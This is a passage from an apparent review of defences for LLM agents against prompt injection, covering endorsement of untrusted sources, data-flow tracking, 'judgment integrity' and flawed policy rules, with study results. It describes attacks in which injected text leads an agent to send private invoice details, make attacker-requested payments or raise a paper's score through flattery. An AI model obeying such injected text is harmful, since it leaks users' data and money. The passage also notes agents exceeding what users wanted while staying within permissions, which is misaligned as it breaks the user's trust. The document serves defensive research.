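### Endorsing a hostile source

One endorsement causes less fatigue than ten approvals, but a mistaken endorsement can do more damage. Suppose an attacker has added a payment to the ten-item email. Once the user endorses the email, the software treats the attacker's request as trusted and makes the payment without another prompt. With separate approvals, the user would at least see the payment's recipient before the money was sent.

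People may not notice a problem with the source. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with an assistant that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. The study didn't test endorsement requests, and an explicit question about a source might make people more careful.

Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work, but suggest showing the data's labels and origin. They decided against a matching feature that would let users declare private data public in one step, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Whether to endorse a long email arguably does too. A safer form of endorsement might cover only selected items or permit only certain actions afterwards.

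### Actions that break no rule

An agent can do harm through a series of permitted actions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a report, which it then sends to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both approved, but the report contains details the user wanted to withhold.

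More detailed tracking can catch this. Hossain and colleagues recorded which files each new file came from and compared the result with the user's instructions. They tested two small models, each in 120 attacked runs. Blocking on this basis reduced the number of runs in which something unauthorised happened from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The method depends on complete records. When some were missing, the software caught 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, compared with 86% with complete records.

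A rule can also block the attacker's goal without preventing all the harm. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the money the attacker had requested to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. The attack success rate was still zero because the attacker didn't receive the money.

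Some failures involve no suspicious transfer of data or money at all. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, which turns a program into machine code and is correct if the result behaves as the program specifies. An agent likewise turns a request into actions, and those actions should reflect what the user intended. Qu and colleagues call this intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four conditions:

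- **Instruction integrity:** every action stems from the user's instructions, or from material that the user told the agent to follow.
- **Data flow integrity:** data goes only where its origin allows.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does only what it claims to do.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant or manipulative text doesn't change the agent's decisions.

Instruction, data flow and tool integrity concern faithful execution, and software can enforce them at least partly. Judgment integrity concerns whether the agent reached the right decision. If J(q, d) is the agent's decision on a request q after reading data d, the condition is

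J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every added text δ that wouldn't change the correct answer. For example, suppose an agent is reviewing a scientific paper, and the authors insert a claim that leading experts consider it the best work in the field. The claim doesn't improve the research, so the score should stay the same. If the score rises, the agent has failed this condition, even though it has used only the tools it was meant to use.

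Separating instructions from data doesn't solve this problem, because the agent has to read the paper to review it. Qu and colleagues judge that CaMeL fully enforces instruction and data flow integrity but does nothing for judgment integrity. Without judgment integrity, an agent can also send a manager a false summary or choose a poor laptop because of misleading reviews. A $1,000 spending limit caps the loss, but the payment check would still approve a poor laptop that costs $900.

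Qu and colleagues answer the objection that judgment integrity is too vague by arguing that naming it exposes a gap most defences ignore. They accept that no current system can meet all four conditions, and present the conditions as a standard for comparing defences. This is reasonable, but the formula covers only part of good judgment. For example, a reviewer that gives every paper the same score satisfies it perfectly. The formula also handles forged evidence poorly. A false test result may change the answer that even a careful reader would give from the documents available, so whether it counts as irrelevant text is unclear.

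An agent can also cause harm through its answers rather than its tools. With LEANGUARD, attacks that relied on the text of the response succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without it. In the medical tests, some attacks aimed to make the agent give a wrong diagnosis or ignore a patient's allergies, which may not require a tool call.

Deterministic checks also let ordinary mistakes through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents could stay within their permissions and still do more than the user wanted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't catch misread requests or invented facts, so the checks can replace only the approvals that exist for security. Some of the approvals that Prudentia removes might have caught such a mistake.

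### Errors in rules, labels and code

Even a checker that works perfectly can enforce the wrong rule. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review published in July 2026, found that none of the enforcement work it covered examined what happens when the policy is wrong.

In October, Yu and colleagues at the company Corners measured such errors by using a language model to turn written customer-service policies into rules that code could enforce. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the rules it proposed for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. For example, the retailer's policy required agents to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past that step.

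Ordinary code found these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, then repaired or rejected the faulty rules. But a rule can have a valid structure and still mean the wrong thing. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. In a replay of recorded conversations, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those that had ended successfully.

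Rules that are too loose are harder to notice because nobody complains about them. *Sapien* (2026) reports imprecise policies in 1.8% of AgentDojo cases and 16% of cases in Toolathlon, another agent benchmark. One policy restricted which payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. Another misnamed a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted.

Correcting a rule that blocks too little can also stop an agent from completing harmless tasks. In Yu and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, one rule checked an argument that its tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. Correcting it cut the attacks that led to an executed call from 15 of 105 to none, but also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. The corrected rule refused any target that the user hadn't named, and many of the tasks required the agent to find the right person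 or channel by reading.

Labels can be wrong as well. Yan built software in which a language model sorts tools into categories such as "delete" and "spend", so that a user can ban a whole category. In a simulation, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. When the model classified 10 difficult tools repeatedly, it gave 5 of them inconsistent action labels.

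The checking code may have flaws, like the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. Sankar and colleagues address this by proving that LEANGUARD's checker allows only calls that satisfy the written rules. In their customer-service tests, unprotected agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules, and LEANGUARD let none through. The proof does not cover the translation of the original policy into rules, the code that reports the state of the outside world, or the step that decides whether a customer has agreed to something. In the tests, a language model performed that last step and sometimes recorded a customer's confirmation incorrectly.

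### What inspection and testing can achieve

Defenders of fixed rules rightly reply that people can inspect and test them. When Sankar and colleagues replayed their customer-service tests, the checker reproduced all 7,720 of its decisions. An engineer who finds a wrong decision can trace it to a rule, correct the rule and confirm that the checker now decides the same call correctly. An error in a classifier is harder to trace, and retraining the classifier to fix it may change other decisions.

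Imperfect rules can also be very useful. In Yu and colleagues' tests, rules cut the share of an airline agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and a retail agent's from 30.8% to 6.9%. These figures use a strict reading of when a customer has confirmed a change.

But *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based checker, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". It recommends testing every rule, introducing deliberate errors to see whether the tests catch them, and using scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules. These methods can reveal many mistakes, though they can't cover every tool and task.

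Each kind of test also misses some problems. Replaying successful conversations finds rules that refuse legitimate work, but not rules that would let an attack through. Checking each rule separately misses conflicts between rules. Yu and colleagues constructed two rules that each passed their checks but blocked each other's required tools.

Testing works best when the correct result is known in advance. A payment above the limit should always fail, so a developer can test amounts just below and just above it. Developers can also test a paper-reviewing agent by adding flattery to a paper and comparing the scores. But they can't try every wording, and a score that doesn't change could still be wrong.
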